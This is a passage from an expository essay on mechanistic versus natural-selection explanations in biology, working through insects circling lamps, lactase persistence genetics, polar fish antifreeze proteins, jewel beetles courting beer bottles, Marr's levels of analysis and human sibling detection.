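Finally, they simulated an insect with a simple rule for turning its back to the light. It turns at a speed of k₁θ, where θ is the angle between the direction of its back and the direction of the lamp. In the example runs k₁ was 15 per second, so an insect 10° off would begin turning at 150° per second. Weaker or equally simple rules pulled its back towards the true vertical and kept its body in line with its direction of travel. With one set of values, the simulated insect orbited, stalled or flipped over depending only on where it started. In 300 runs with random values, it typically stayed at about the same distance from the lamp. Without the response to light, it typically moved away at 1.85 metres per second. When a simulated insect instead held the lamp at a fixed angle, as if using it as a compass, its paths did not look much like the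 real ones.

The other explanations also fit the evidence poorly. LEDs give off almost no heat but still trap insects, and blinded insects would not fly in such predictable patterns. The dorsal light response is the best explanation so far of what most insects do close to a lamp. Fabian and colleagues did not study how insects arrive from further away. They found only one experiment that had tracked moths over a long distance. In that experiment, 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended up at the lamp.

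Even at close range, some moths may do something besides tilting. Three oleander hawkmoths flew over the laboratory lamps without tilting, although outdoor lamps readily trap the same species, and nobody knows why. In indoor tests on another moth, *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025) found that a third of the males flew directly towards the lamp. Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024), in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, exposed 428 wild moths to brief pulses of light, and one kind of pulse increased both erratic flight and flight towards the light.

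### Four questions to ask of an explanation

The lamp study suggests a short test for any proposed mechanistic explanation. The explanation should identify the parts, what each part does, and the order in which things happen, and it should let us predict what will happen if someone alters a part.

The dorsal light response passes, with a gap. The eyes detect the brightest region, nerves and muscles turn the insect's back to it, and the wings then push the insect in a new direction. The gap is between the eyes and the muscles, where the simulation has only the number k₁. Fabian and colleagues altered the light that reaches the eyes, but they disabled the response itself only in the simulation. In some species, the response runs partly through the ocelli, small simple eyes separate from the large compound ones. The evidence would be stronger if covering the ocelli made the insects tilt and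 circle less.

The compass account also passes. It has a part that registers the direction of the light and a rule for steering by it, and it predicts what should happen when the lamps change over. It was a good mechanistic explanation, but the evidence contradicted it. Once we have used the four questions to establish that an account is a mechanistic explanation, we still need experiments to find out whether it is true.

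Suppose somebody says insects circle lamps because they evolved to steer by the sky. This may well be true. Fabian and colleagues point out that the sky has been the brightest thing in view for as long as insects have flown, which would explain why turning one's back to the light is so widespread, though they didn't measure how much the habit helped ancestral insects. But the explanation leaves out which parts of an insect are involved and what they do. It is equally true of an insect that uses the moon to hold its course and of one that uses the brightness overhead to stay upright. These two insects would behave differently when the lamps changed over, and someone who knew only that insects evolved to steer by the sky couldn't tell which behaviour to expect.

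"Moths gather at lamps because they are phototactic" also doesn't explain the behavior. "Phototactic" means moving in response to light, so the sentence only redescribes what the moths do. Millière and Buckner contrast this kind of redescription with mechanistic explanation.

An explanation that fails the test may still be a good explanation of another kind. Ross (2024), in *Explanation in Biology*, reports that philosophers increasingly accept that scientific explanations are diverse and that some draw much of their power from mathematics. One example is the square-cube law, by which an animal's weight grows faster than the strength of its legs as it gets bigger. This helps explain why animals can only get so big, even though it doesn't describe how any particular animal works.

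### Is natural selection itself a mechanism?

Biologists often call natural selection a mechanism. Millstein's *Evolution*, a survey of the philosophy of evolution, counts both selection and random drift as mechanisms. If selection is a mechanism, someone could object that explaining a trait by selection is already a mechanistic explanation, so it is a mistake to contrast the two.

Philosophers have argued about whether selection meets the stricter definitions of a mechanism. Skipper and Millstein (2004), in *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, compared it with the definition from Machamer and colleagues and a similar one by Stuart Glennan, and concluded that it fits neither. Their reasons, as Havstad (2011) summarises them in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, are that selection lacks the required kind of organisation, that the activities of its parts don't capture how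 one stage leads to the next, and that it is not regular enough. In a small population, for example, drift can make the better-camouflaged form rarer. Skipper and Millstein still thought that the mechanistic approach could make sense of selection.

Benjamin Barros replied in 2008 that selection is a mechanism, but a stochastic one, meaning that it makes an outcome probable without guaranteeing it. He thought it works at two levels. In his example, crabs on a shore eat snails, some of which have shells with high spires and others low ones. At the individual level, a crab that attacks a snail is more likely to succeed if the snail's spire is high. At the population level, many such attacks gradually increase the share of snails with low spires. Barros then restated the example in general terms to describe the mechanism of natural selection in any population.

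Havstad accepts that the crabs and snails form a mechanism but rejects Barros's general version. Without the crabs and snails, that version describes only a source of selective pressure acting on a population with different forms, which would also fit a person picking the black marbles out of a bowl. Havstad compares natural selection to respiration. Mammals breathe with lungs, fish with gills and insects through openings called spiracles. Each has its own mechanism, but there is no general mechanism of respiration whose parts are a "respirator" and a "respiratee".

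Barros could answer the point about marbles by adding reproduction to his description, since marbles leave no offspring. The comparison with respiration is harder to answer. In the general version, all that crabs, birds and antibiotics have in common is that they do the selecting, so calling them parts of one mechanism doesn't explain how any of them works. Havstad seems right to conclude that particular cases of selection can be mechanisms, but that selection in general is too varied to be one.

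The objection fails even if Barros is right, because a mechanism explains the outcome it produces. The crab mechanism starts with a population of snails with mixed shells and ends with one in which low spires are more common. Its parts are whole snails and whole crabs. The mechanism explains a change in the population, and it can pass all four questions as an explanation of that change. The mechanism that builds a snail's shell has different parts, such as the tissue that secretes the shell, and a different outcome, a single shell.

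Likewise, if Majerus had kept all birds away from his moths for twenty years, later generations would probably have included more dark moths. But the moths already flying would not have changed colour or stopped tilting their backs towards a lamp.

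## Lactase persistence explained both ways

Most mammals, including most people, largely stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, around weaning. About 35% of people keep making it as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. Biologists have worked out much of the trait's mechanism and have strong evidence that selection made it common in some populations, so we can compare the two kinds of explanation for a single trait.

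Lactose, the sugar in milk, consists of two smaller sugars, glucose and galactose, joined by a chemical bond. Lactase sits on the surface of the cells lining the small intestine and breaks this bond, and the cells absorb the two sugars. In an adult who makes little lactase, the lactose passes into the large intestine, where bacteria ferment it, often causing pain, bloating and diarrhoea. Such adults can still drink modest amounts of milk. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* points out that they can also eat cheese and yogurt, which contain less lactose.

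### From one letter of DNA to an enzyme

Cells make the enzyme lactase from a gene called LCT. They first transcribe the gene, or copy it into messenger RNA, and then use the copy to make the enzyme. *The molecular basis of lactase persistence* (Cohen, Swallow and Walker, 2024) reviews what is known about why some adults' cells keep transcribing LCT.

Much of the answer lies in an enhancer for LCT, a stretch of DNA that increases transcription of LCT when certain proteins attach to it. The enhancer is inside a neighbouring gene called MCM6. At one position in the enhancer, 13,910 DNA letters before the start of LCT, a chromosome can have either a C, which is the older version, or a T, which geneticists call −13910*T.

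A protein called Oct-1 binds more strongly to the T version of the enhancer. Oct-1 seems to work with other proteins attached nearby, and together they stimulate LCT's promoter, the stretch of DNA at the start of the gene where transcription begins. The cells therefore keep transcribing LCT and making lactase after childhood. Someone with a T on one chromosome and a C on the other makes an intermediate amount of lactase. That amount is usually sufficient to digest milk without symptoms, so one T is enough for persistence.

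### Testing the links

Everyone has two copies of LCT, one from each parent. If their sequences differ slightly, researchers can tell which copy a piece of messenger RNA came from. Studies of people with differing copies showed that whatever causes persistence acts only on the copy of LCT on its own chromosome. This suggested that the cause was in the DNA near the gene, since a hormone, for example, would reach both copies.

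In 2002, Enattah and colleagues found that −13910*T was associated with lactase persistence in Finnish families. This did not show that it caused persistence, because in Europeans it always occurs with another variant about 8,000 letters further from LCT. Either variant could have been the cause, so researchers had to test −13910*T by itself.

Lewinsky and colleagues did this in 2005 using luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. They joined the luciferase gene to the LCT promoter and the enhancer, then put the combined DNA into human colon cancer cells, which glow more brightly when the promoter is more active. The promoter was more active with the T than with the C. They also found that Oct-1 was the main protein binding at this position, and that it bound more strongly to the T.

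Four other proteins bind close by, and disrupting the binding sites for three of them abolished the enhancer's activity. Extra Oct-1 increased the enhancer's activity in cells more than any of the others did, but only if the researchers also added HNF-1A, a protein that binds to both the enhancer and the promoter. So the T's effect depends on the DNA around it, and Oct-1 could not keep LCT active by binding to the same letters just anywhere in the genome.

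Colon cancer cells in a dish differ from a small intestine, and a short experiment can't show whether an effect lasts into adulthood. In 2012, Fang and colleagues put the T version into mice together with the LCT promoter and a reporter gene, whose activity they could measure. The promoter stayed active as the mice grew up.

### Why babies don't need the T

These experiments don't explain the timing. Babies with two Cs make plenty of lactase, so something must turn LCT down later in childhood, and the T must somehow prevent this.

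The likely cause is methylation, in which cells attach small chemical tags to their DNA. Tags on an enhancer tend to stop proteins from binding to it. In 2016, Labrie and colleagues examined small intestine samples from people in Lithuania and found less LCT messenger RNA in cells where the enhancer was more heavily tagged. Adults with two Ts had few tags there, those with one T had more, and those with none had the most. Another group found that lactase activity in young hospital patients of European ancestry correlated more closely with methylation than with the variant itself.

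Cohen and colleagues suggest how the T might keep the tags off. In a baby, the enhancer is untagged and Oct-1 can bind to either version. It binds more strongly to the T, where it may help three neighbouring proteins that reduce methylation elsewhere in the genome. On a chromosome with the C, tags build up after weaning until Oct-1 can hardly bind. This account is plausible, but nobody has shown that Oct-1 helps these proteins. Researchers have also assumed, without checking, that the enhancer is untagged in healthy children who make lactase.

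By the four questions used on the lamp experiments, this is a good but incomplete mechanistic explanation. It identifies the parts and what most of them do, and experimenters have changed a single letter and seen the expected effect. Researchers still only partly understand how the C version shuts down with age and how the T version avoids this.

### Why the variant spread

The mechanism would be the same even if only one family in the world had −13910*T. To explain why the variant is common in northern Europe, we need to know what happened to the people who carried it.

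People domesticated sheep, goats and cattle about 10,000 years ago, and some began to use the milk. The selection explanation is that adults in these populations who kept making lactase left more descendants than adults who didn't, and the descendants inherited the variant.

Some of the evidence comes from living people's DNA. A new mutation arises on one chromosome, with particular variants around it. Chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation, so the stretch that carriers of the mutation share gets shorter over time. Most common variants are old, so the shared stretch around them is short. In Europeans, the stretch around −13910*T is still long. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, take this as evidence that the variant is recent and has been under strong selection.

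Migration can also produce a long shared stretch. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025) studied about 8,000 present-day and ancient genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Carriers of −13910*T there share a stretch of about 870,000 letters, very similar to the one in ancient herders from the Eurasian steppe. Its length is about what we would expect if people with steppe ancestry brought it to South Asia 3,500 years ago. In most South Asian groups, the variant's frequency rises with steppe ancestry, and the fit is so close (r² = 0.97) that little is left for selection to explain.

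The variant is far more common than ancestry predicts in two groups of herders, the Toda of southern India (61% of chromosomes) and the Gujjar of Pakistan (67.5%). Both groups also have more steppe ancestry around LCT than in the rest of their DNA. Selection would produce this pattern if it favoured the variant after migrants introduced it. A Toda herder and another South Indian who both carry −13910*T go on making lactase in the same way, but local selection explains why the variant is common among the Toda and not among other South Indians.

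### How strong, and when?

Cohen and colleagues cite estimates of the selection coefficient of about 3% to 19% in some northern European populations. By the haploid arithmetic used earlier, and with 28 years to a generation, a variant would take about 5,400 years to go from 1% to 75% with a 3% advantage, but only about 900 years with a 19% advantage. (The real pace would differ, because people have two copies of the gene and one T is enough.)

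Estimates from ancient DNA are lower. Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, fitted curves to the variant's frequency in about 1,800 prehistoric people from Europe and Asia. They estimated an advantage of 1.1% to 1.7% per generation overall and 1% to 6.3% in the British Isles. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, but the variant did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC.

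Lactase persistence spread unevenly among people who kept dairy animals. According to *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*, its average frequency over the last 3,000 years was 31% in Europe but 6% in Central Asia, where herders seem to have adapted through their customs instead, and perhaps their gut bacteria.

Newer studies have tried to date the selection. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, used a model that allows for mixing between populations, which can change a variant's frequency without selection. They infer strong selection in Europe until about 100 generations (roughly 2,800 years) ago, and weaker selection since. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe*, however, detects selection around LCT in Europeans of the historical period but not in those of the Bronze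 or Iron Age. These results may be compatible, because the second method looks for stretches of DNA that have already become unusually common, so it may detect selection only after it has acted for some time.

### Milk, famine and disease

The usual explanation for why persistence was an advantage was that milk is nourishing. It contains calories and calcium, and the calcium might have been especially valuable in northern Europe, where weak sunlight leaves people short of vitamin D. In hot, dry places, milk might have been safer to drink than the water. If nourishment was the reason, selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk.

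Evershed and colleagues tested this with old pots. Fat from food soaks into pottery, and the carbon in milk fat differs measurably from the carbon in an animal's body fat. They collected results for 6,899 fat residues from 554 sites and mapped how common milk was in each region and period. People used milk widely from the beginning of farming in Europe, when almost none of them were lactase persistent.

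The researchers then compared two models of the variant's spread. In one, selection was stronger where and when more of the residues came from milk. In the other, selection was constant across places and times. The milk model explained the ancient DNA no better than the constant one. Simulations had shown that the method could detect a link with milk use, even with fairly noisy data.

They also looked at about 337,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Of those without the variant, 92% mainly used fresh cows' milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The variant made no meaningful difference to how long people lived, how many children they had, their vitamin D levels or their bone density. If drinking milk without lactase does so little harm in Britain today, it is hard to see how stomach cramps alone could have caused such strong selection.

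Evershed and colleagues suggest that the harm depended on conditions that most British people no longer face. When crops failed, hungry people would have used up their other food and drunk fresh milk, and diarrhoea can kill someone who is already badly malnourished. They call this the "crisis mechanism". In their "chronic mechanism", people living in crowded settlements close to animals caught more infections, and the extra loss of fluid from undigested milk made these more dangerous. (These are mechanisms of selection, like the crabs eating snails.)

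There are no records of prehistoric famines or infections, so the researchers used swings in population size as a sign of famine and the density of settlements as a sign of exposure to disease. They estimated both from more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

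Those large ratios show only that these models did much better than constant selection. Sunlight, the stand-in for the calcium hypothesis, also did better. Evershed and colleagues warn that this may be because sunlight varies with latitude, which is also related to where the variant began and how people carried it across Europe. Population size and settlement density could be misleading for similar reasons. So the evidence that the strength of selection did not depend on how much milk people used is better than the evidence for famine or disease. Even that evidence depends on pots, which are an imperfect guide to how much fresh milk adults drank.

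The study also covers only part of the world. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports that other researchers hope the study will prompt a fresh look at Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. They also want to know how milk drinking became widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where few people have ever been lactose tolerant.

If Evershed and colleagues are right, biologists were wrong for decades about why persistence spread, but nobody had to revise the molecular account. Oct-1 binds more strongly to the T whether the T spread because milk fed people in good years or because carriers survived drinking it in bad ones. Discoveries about the mechanism can also leave the selection explanation unchanged. Labrie's results on methylation added a step to the account of how the T works, but they gave no reason to think carriers had more or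 fewer children.

### Other letters in the same enhancer

Many lactase-persistent people in Africa do not have −13910*T. *Convergent adaptation of human lactase persistence in Africa and Europe* (Tishkoff et al., 2007) reported that other variants in the same enhancer are associated with persistence in Africa. One of them, −14010*C, is common in East Africa.

Some of the evidence for these variants came from lactose tolerance tests, in which a volunteer drinks lactose and researchers measure how far the volunteer's blood glucose rises. It rises more if lactase is splitting the lactose. *Screening of variants for lactase persistence/non-persistence* describes how this test linked −14010*C to persistence, and how luciferase experiments showed that −14010*C, −13907*G and −13915*G make the LCT promoter more active.

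The variants do not all work the same way. −13907*G and −13915*G lie next to or within the site where Oct-1 binds in people with −13910*T, and they seem to strengthen its binding, although results differ between studies. −14010*C is in a second Oct-1 site and strengthens binding only if the neighbouring HNF-1A site is intact. A fourth variant, −14009*G, attracts a different protein, c-Ets-1, which often binds near Oct-1. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested any of these four variants in transgenic mice, so the evidence that they keep LCT active in the long term is weaker than for −13910*T.

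The advantage of persistence was probably similar in these populations. In *The Genetic Variation of Lactase Persistence Alleles in Sudan and South Sudan*, Hollfelder, Babiker and colleagues (2021) found that persistence variants were more common in herding peoples than in their non-herding neighbours, which hints at selection.

The African variants also help show whether selection favoured lactase persistence itself, which the European evidence leaves uncertain. Selection in Europe favoured a long stretch of DNA, and Kerdoncuff and colleagues mention recent findings that genes near LCT may have been under selection for their role in immunity, independently of lactase. In Sober's terms, there may have been selection *of* −13910*T without selection *for* persistence. But the African variants arose separately, on chromosomes with different neighbouring variants, and it would be a strange coincidence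 if several mutations that maintain lactase production had each spread because of something else nearby. This makes it more likely that selection favoured persistence itself, though an immune gene could still have contributed in Europe.

The table lists some findings that would count against one explanation or the other.

| Possible finding | Effect on the mechanistic explanation | Effect on the selection explanation |
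|---|---|---|
| Changing the T back to a C in a persistent adult's intestinal cells makes no difference to LCT | Overturns the claim that the T keeps LCT active | The T still spread, but perhaps only because it accompanied the variant that mattered |
| The T keeps LCT active even when Oct-1 cannot bind | Overturns the Oct-1 step | None |
| Migration alone accounts for the rise of −13910*T in Europe | None | Overturns it for Europe |
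| Better records show that the variant spread no faster where famine and disease were common | None | Overturns famine and disease as the reason, but not selection itself |

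## What a selection history leaves open about the mechanism

In Finland and in East Africa, different DNA variants in the same enhancer keep adults making lactase, and either variant would have helped someone who depended on milk. Selection acts on a mechanism through its effects on survival and reproduction. If two mechanisms have the same effects, we can't infer which one an organism has from the fact that selection favoured those effects.

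We can state the argument exactly. Let m be a mechanism, E an environment, and b(m, E) the behaviour that the mechanism produces in that environment. ("Behaviour" here includes things like digesting milk.) Let W be fitness, the average number of offspring. Suppose that a mechanism affects fitness only through the behaviour it produces:

W(m, E) = F(b(m, E), E),

where F gives the number of offspring that result from behaving in a certain way in a certain environment. Now take two mechanisms, m₁ and m₂, that produced the same behaviour in every environment their bearers' ancestors lived in:

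b(m₁, E) = b(m₂, E) for every past E.

So W(m₁, E) = W(m₂, E) in all those environments. The selection coefficient between the two mechanisms is zero, so p′ = p in the haploid calculation, and selection does not change the share of either. The equations also don't cover new environments, where the two mechanisms may produce different behaviour.

For example, imagine a species in which some birds fly south when there are fewer than 13 hours of daylight, and others when the average temperature falls below 12°C. As long as the temperature fell below 12°C in the same week that the days shortened to 13 hours, both kinds left together and survived equally well. If the climate then warms, the first kind will leave on the old date and the second kind will leave later. Somebody who knew only that migration had saved the birds' ancestors from starving in winter could not predict which birds would leave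 later.

### Cost and ease of mutation

In practice, fitness never depends on a mechanism through behaviour alone. Building and running a mechanism takes energy, and one mechanism may take more than another. If c(m) is the number of offspring lost to this cost, then

W(m, E) = F(b(m, E), E) − c(m),

and of two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, selection favours the cheaper.

When two mechanisms do the same job but one is slightly less efficient, whether the difference matters to selection depends on the size of the population. *Evolution as Explanation* (Kim, 2022) gives the strength of selection relative to drift as Nₑs, where s is the selection coefficient and Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals adjusted for complications such as choosy mating. Suppose the less efficient mechanism reduces its bearer's offspring by one in 100,000, so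 that s is 0.00001. With an effective population of 10,000, Nₑs is 0.1, and chance will largely determine which mechanism becomes common. With ten million, Nₑs is 100, and selection will matter far more than drift. Kim criticizes neuroscientists for explaining almost any feature of the nervous system as something selection made efficient, when drift can leave inefficient features in place in small populations.

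Mutation also limits which mechanisms are likely to evolve, because it can only alter what an organism already has. A mechanism that is one mutation away will probably arise many times before one that needs twenty particular mutations. Once the first is common, the second may offer no further advantage. So we should expect mechanisms that take fairly few resources and use parts the ancestors already had. But a biologist can't work out from the trait's advantage which parts those were.

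### Antifreeze at both poles

The blood of a typical sea fish freezes between −0.7°C and −1.0°C, while seawater freezes at −1.9°C. As Zhuang and Cheng (2021) explain in *Propagation of a De Novo Gene under Natural Selection*, if the water is colder than a fish's own freezing point, ice crystals that get into its body will grow and kill it. Some fish survive because they make proteins that bind to the crystals and stop them growing. The selection pressure is unusually clear, and geologists can date its onset to about 15 million years ago in the Southern Ocean and about 3 million years ago in the Arctic, when those seas iced over.

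The notothenioids, the main group of Antarctic fish, are only distantly related to the cods of the Arctic. *Convergent evolution of antifreeze glycoproteins in Antarctic notothenioid fish and Arctic cod* (Chen, DeVries and Cheng, 1997) reported that both nevertheless make nearly identical antifreeze glycoproteins. Each protein repeats the same unit of three amino acids from four to more than 55 times, with a pair of sugars attached to the first amino acid of every unit.

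The genes show that the Arctic cod did not evolve from the same stock as the Antarctic fish, the notothenioids. Some biologists had argued that it did, according to the US science-funding agency NSF (1997). *Evolution of antifreeze glycoprotein gene from a trypsinogen gene*, a companion paper from 1997, traced the notothenioid antifreeze gene to a gene for trypsinogen, from which the pancreas makes a digestive enzyme. A stretch of nine DNA letters, partly outside the coding region, duplicated over and over to produce the new gene's repeats, and the new gene lost the parts of the old one it didn't use. The cod gene came from DNA that had never coded for a protein.

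In this case selection produced almost the same protein twice, so a biologist who knew how the Antarctic protein worked could have guessed correctly how the cod's worked. That guess would be wrong for many other polar fish. *Helical Antifreeze Proteins Have Independently Evolved in Fishes on Four Occasions* lists three more types of antifreeze protein (I, II and III), which Zhuang and Cheng describe as structurally distinct, although they protect fish in the same way.

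Ancestry accounts for some of the differences among antifreeze proteins. Type II evolved from a protein resembling those that bind sugars, according to *Origin of an antifreeze protein gene in response to Cenozoic climate change*. Type III probably evolved from an enzyme that already bound ice weakly. *The Spruce Budworm Genome* describes how selection could improve ice-binding in one copy of that enzyme's gene after the gene duplicated. According to the same paper, smelt got their type II gene from herring, a route that no one would infer from the danger of freezing.

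Smelt also protect themselves by filling their blood with glycerol, which lowers the blood's freezing point almost to that of seawater, much as salt would. *Smelt was the likely beneficiary of an antifreeze gene laterally transferred* describes this as a burden on the fish, because they keep losing glycerol to the sea, probably through their skin and gills. Judging by that burden alone, we would expect this use of glycerol to be rare, but smelt rely on it.

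A drop of blood is enough to tell whether a fish is protected by dissolved substances such as glycerol or by antifreeze proteins. Zhuang and Cheng froze a drop of serum (blood without its cells and clotting proteins), warmed it until one minute ice crystal was left, and then slowly cooled it again. Dissolved substances lower the temperature at which ice melts and the temperature at which it starts to grow by the same amount. Antifreeze proteins open a gap between the two, because they keep the crystal from growing until it is some way below its melting point. The gap was 0.86°C to 1.1°C in four species of cod from the Arctic and the Labrador coast, and 0.4°C in the tomcod, which lives in milder water. Selection gives us good reason to expect that fish in the iciest water will have the most protection, but we need the test to find out what protects them.

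### Beetles and beer bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with a beer bottle in Dongara, Western Australia. They soon found more males on other bottles. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large and cannot fly.

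They then set out four bottles as a test. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their results. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and a total of six males mounted them. The males stayed on until the researchers removed them. One stayed even while ants were biting its genitals. The beer can't have attracted them, since the bottles had long been dry and the males didn't gather at the open end.

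The abstract of *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that male beetles responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting from small bumps on it. The beetles are glossy golden-brown, so a bottle may look to a male like a very large female.

The function of the male's response is to find mates, so someone who knew only this would expect him to avoid glass. But suppose the mechanism is "approach anything big, brown and glinting in the right way". As long as females were the only such things in the scrub, this mechanism worked as well as a perfect ability to recognise females. Once bottles appeared, it would lead him to court them too, which a perfect ability to recognise females would have prevented. Insects faced a similar change in their environment when people started lighting lamps.

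The mechanism also predicts that a smooth brown bottle or a bumpy green one should attract fewer males than a bumpy brown one. Gwynne and Rentz proposed colour and reflection after they had seen the mistake, so testing this prediction would give better evidence than the original observation. We still need the function to call the male's response to a bottle a mistake, since a description of his eyes and nerves would cover his response to a female equally well.

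### When history adds nothing

The steps from a selection history to a behaviour form a chain:

history → genome → developed organism → behaviour.

An intermediate cause screens off an earlier one if, once we fully know the intermediate cause, the earlier one adds no information about the effect. If H is the history, O the developed organism and B its behaviour in some particular situation, then

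P(B | O, H) = P(B | O).

If we knew everything about a male beetle's eyes, brain and muscles, learning about its ancestors would not change our prediction of how it will respond to a bottle. An exact copy of the beetle built in a laboratory, with no ancestors, would court the same bottles.

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner applied this idea in an online discussion of human drives: "Given the genome, evolution's influence on human values is screened off." On this view, once we are considering a modern genome, what remains is to find out which solution evolution arrived at. (The discussion was about whether evolution had "hard-coded" those drives.)

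Turner's version conditions on the genome, which is one step earlier in the chain than the developed organism, and this makes it harder to satisfy. Organisms inherit more than genes. A gosling follows a goose rather than a person because it hatches in a nest that its mother built. People also inherit culture. A Toda child acquires a herd of milk animals and the customs for using them from the same parents who pass on −13910*T, and no one could read the herd off the child's DNA. Past selection helped to shape all of these, so history can affect behaviour by routes that bypass the individual's genome. To close those routes, we have to include the inherited environment N and the culture C along with the genome G:

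P(B | G, N, C, H) = P(B | G, N, C).

Turner's claim seems right with those additions and with the rest of the individual's surroundings held fixed, but it describes somebody who has complete information and can work out all its consequences. Researchers have sequenced the human genome, but nobody can work out from it how a parent comes to love a child. Until someone can, selection history remains evidence about the mechanism.

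Suppose a biologist catches an unfamiliar fish in icy water. Before any test, its ancestors' survival there makes it likely that something protects it from freezing. If a test then shows that its serum melts and freezes at the same temperature, the serum contains no working antifreeze protein, whatever the fish's history. But that history still gives the biologist reason to look for another form of protection next, such as glycerol.

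Screening off also applies only to how an individual comes to behave as it does, not to why the behaviour is common in its species.

### The case for starting with function

One could accept everything so far and still think that selection is the best place to start looking for a mechanism. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued for this in *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987), a paper that helped to found evolutionary psychology. They were as critical as Turner of people who go straight from evolution to behaviour, and called psychological mechanisms the missing causal link between the two. Natural selection, they wrote, can't select for behaviour as such, any more than it can select for digestion. It can give an animal teeth, stomach acid and an absorptive colon, and digestion happens when these work. They also made a version of the many-mechanisms argument,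 pointing out that humans and pitcher plants both digest animals but by different physiological means.

However, they thought it "nearly impossible" to discover how a psychological mechanism processes information without knowing its function. They compared the task to working out what a computer program does from its machine code, which is unlikely to succeed without any idea whether the program edits text, keeps accounts or launches the Space Shuttle. Someone who knows that it is a text editor can look for the part that deletes a word.

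Their argument draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that we need to understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. A mechanism includes both the algorithm and the implementation. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives his example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, which includes rules such as "adding zero changes nothing". The algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation is wires and transistors.

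*Vision* (Marr, 1982) describes a mathematical formula, a piece of the retina and a silicon chip that all perform roughly the same operation on an image. The top level of explanation is "rather independent" of the other two levels because it depends only on the task. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) states that the mechanisms depend on the available hardware. This is close to the point about mutation, since evolution also has to use the parts available.

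Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the theory of natural selection can supply the top level for living things. Their main example is helping relatives. According to the theory of kin selection, selection can favour a tendency to help a relative only if

cost to self < benefit to relative × relatedness.

Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so selection favours giving up one offspring to help a relative only if a sibling gains more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight. An animal whose behaviour fits this rule must have some way to tell who its relatives are, how close they are, and how an act will affect its own reproduction and theirs, but the rule does not determine how it does this. One species might treat whoever it grew up with as kin, and another might compare faces or smells. Cosmides and Tooby write that evolutionary theory "does not uniquely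 specify" the program.

They also use the top level to rule out mechanisms that could not solve the problem. In their account, the linguist Noam Chomsky used this test against behaviourists, who thought children learned language by simple associations between stimulus and response. He showed that such a process could not produce all the grammatical sentences of English without also producing ungrammatical ones.

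Cosmides and Tooby say that answering "people learned it" is like explaining vision by saying that light hits the retina and this causes us to see in three dimensions. That explanation leaves out all the steps in between, and so does "evolution did it".

This is a strong case, but it conflates knowing what a mechanism does with knowing why selection favoured it. The programmer could find out that the program is a text editor by watching somebody use it. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published a theory of natural selection. Chomsky used English sentences to describe the task, without drawing on evolution. So these examples show that it helps to know what a mechanism does, but not that we need to know its selection history.

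Cosmides and Tooby could answer that the mind is harder to observe than a heart, and that evolutionary theory suggests tasks nobody would otherwise have thought to look for. The best test of that answer is what the approach has found.

### How people recognise a sibling

In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) tested a prediction based on two selection pressures. Kin selection favours helping close relatives, and selection also favours avoiding sex with them because the children of close relatives tend to be less healthy. They predicted that people have a single system that estimates relatedness and affects both behaviours.

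Nobody can see relatedness directly, so the system would need cues that went along with it in ancestral conditions. Lieberman and colleagues proposed two. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which lets a child be fairly sure that the baby is a sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue because they weren't alive when the older ones were born, so they would have to rely on the second, the number of years the two children lived together while growing up. The researchers expected these years to matter much less, or not at all, when the first cue was present.

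Experimenting on children's upbringing would be unethical, so the researchers surveyed more than 600 people, most of them young adults, who had grown up in different family arrangements. In one part of the study, 154 people answered questions about 287 sibling pairs. They reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney, on a scale from 0 to 6. In other parts, people ranked brother–sister incest among 19 moral offences, or rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling.

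Among people who had not seen their mother caring for a sibling as a newborn, those who had spent more years living with that sibling tended to help them more, feel more disgust at incest and object to it more strongly on moral grounds. Among people who had seen their mother caring for the newborn, the number of years predicted none of these responses.

Older siblings could have had both cues, so the researchers compared the cues in 128 pairs consisting of an older sibling and a younger one. Help for the younger sibling had a correlation of 0.32 with having seen the newborn and 0.24 with years together. But the two cues also had a correlation of 0.66 with each other. To find out how much x tells us about y once we already know z, we can use the partial correlation:

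r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If x is years together, y is help and z is having seen the newborn, the numerator is 0.24 − 0.66 × 0.32, or about 0.03, and the partial correlation is 0.04. Swapping the two cues gives 0.22. Seeing the newborn therefore screens off years together. Once we know whether the older child saw the baby with their mother, knowing how many years the two spent together adds almost nothing to our prediction of how much the older one helps.

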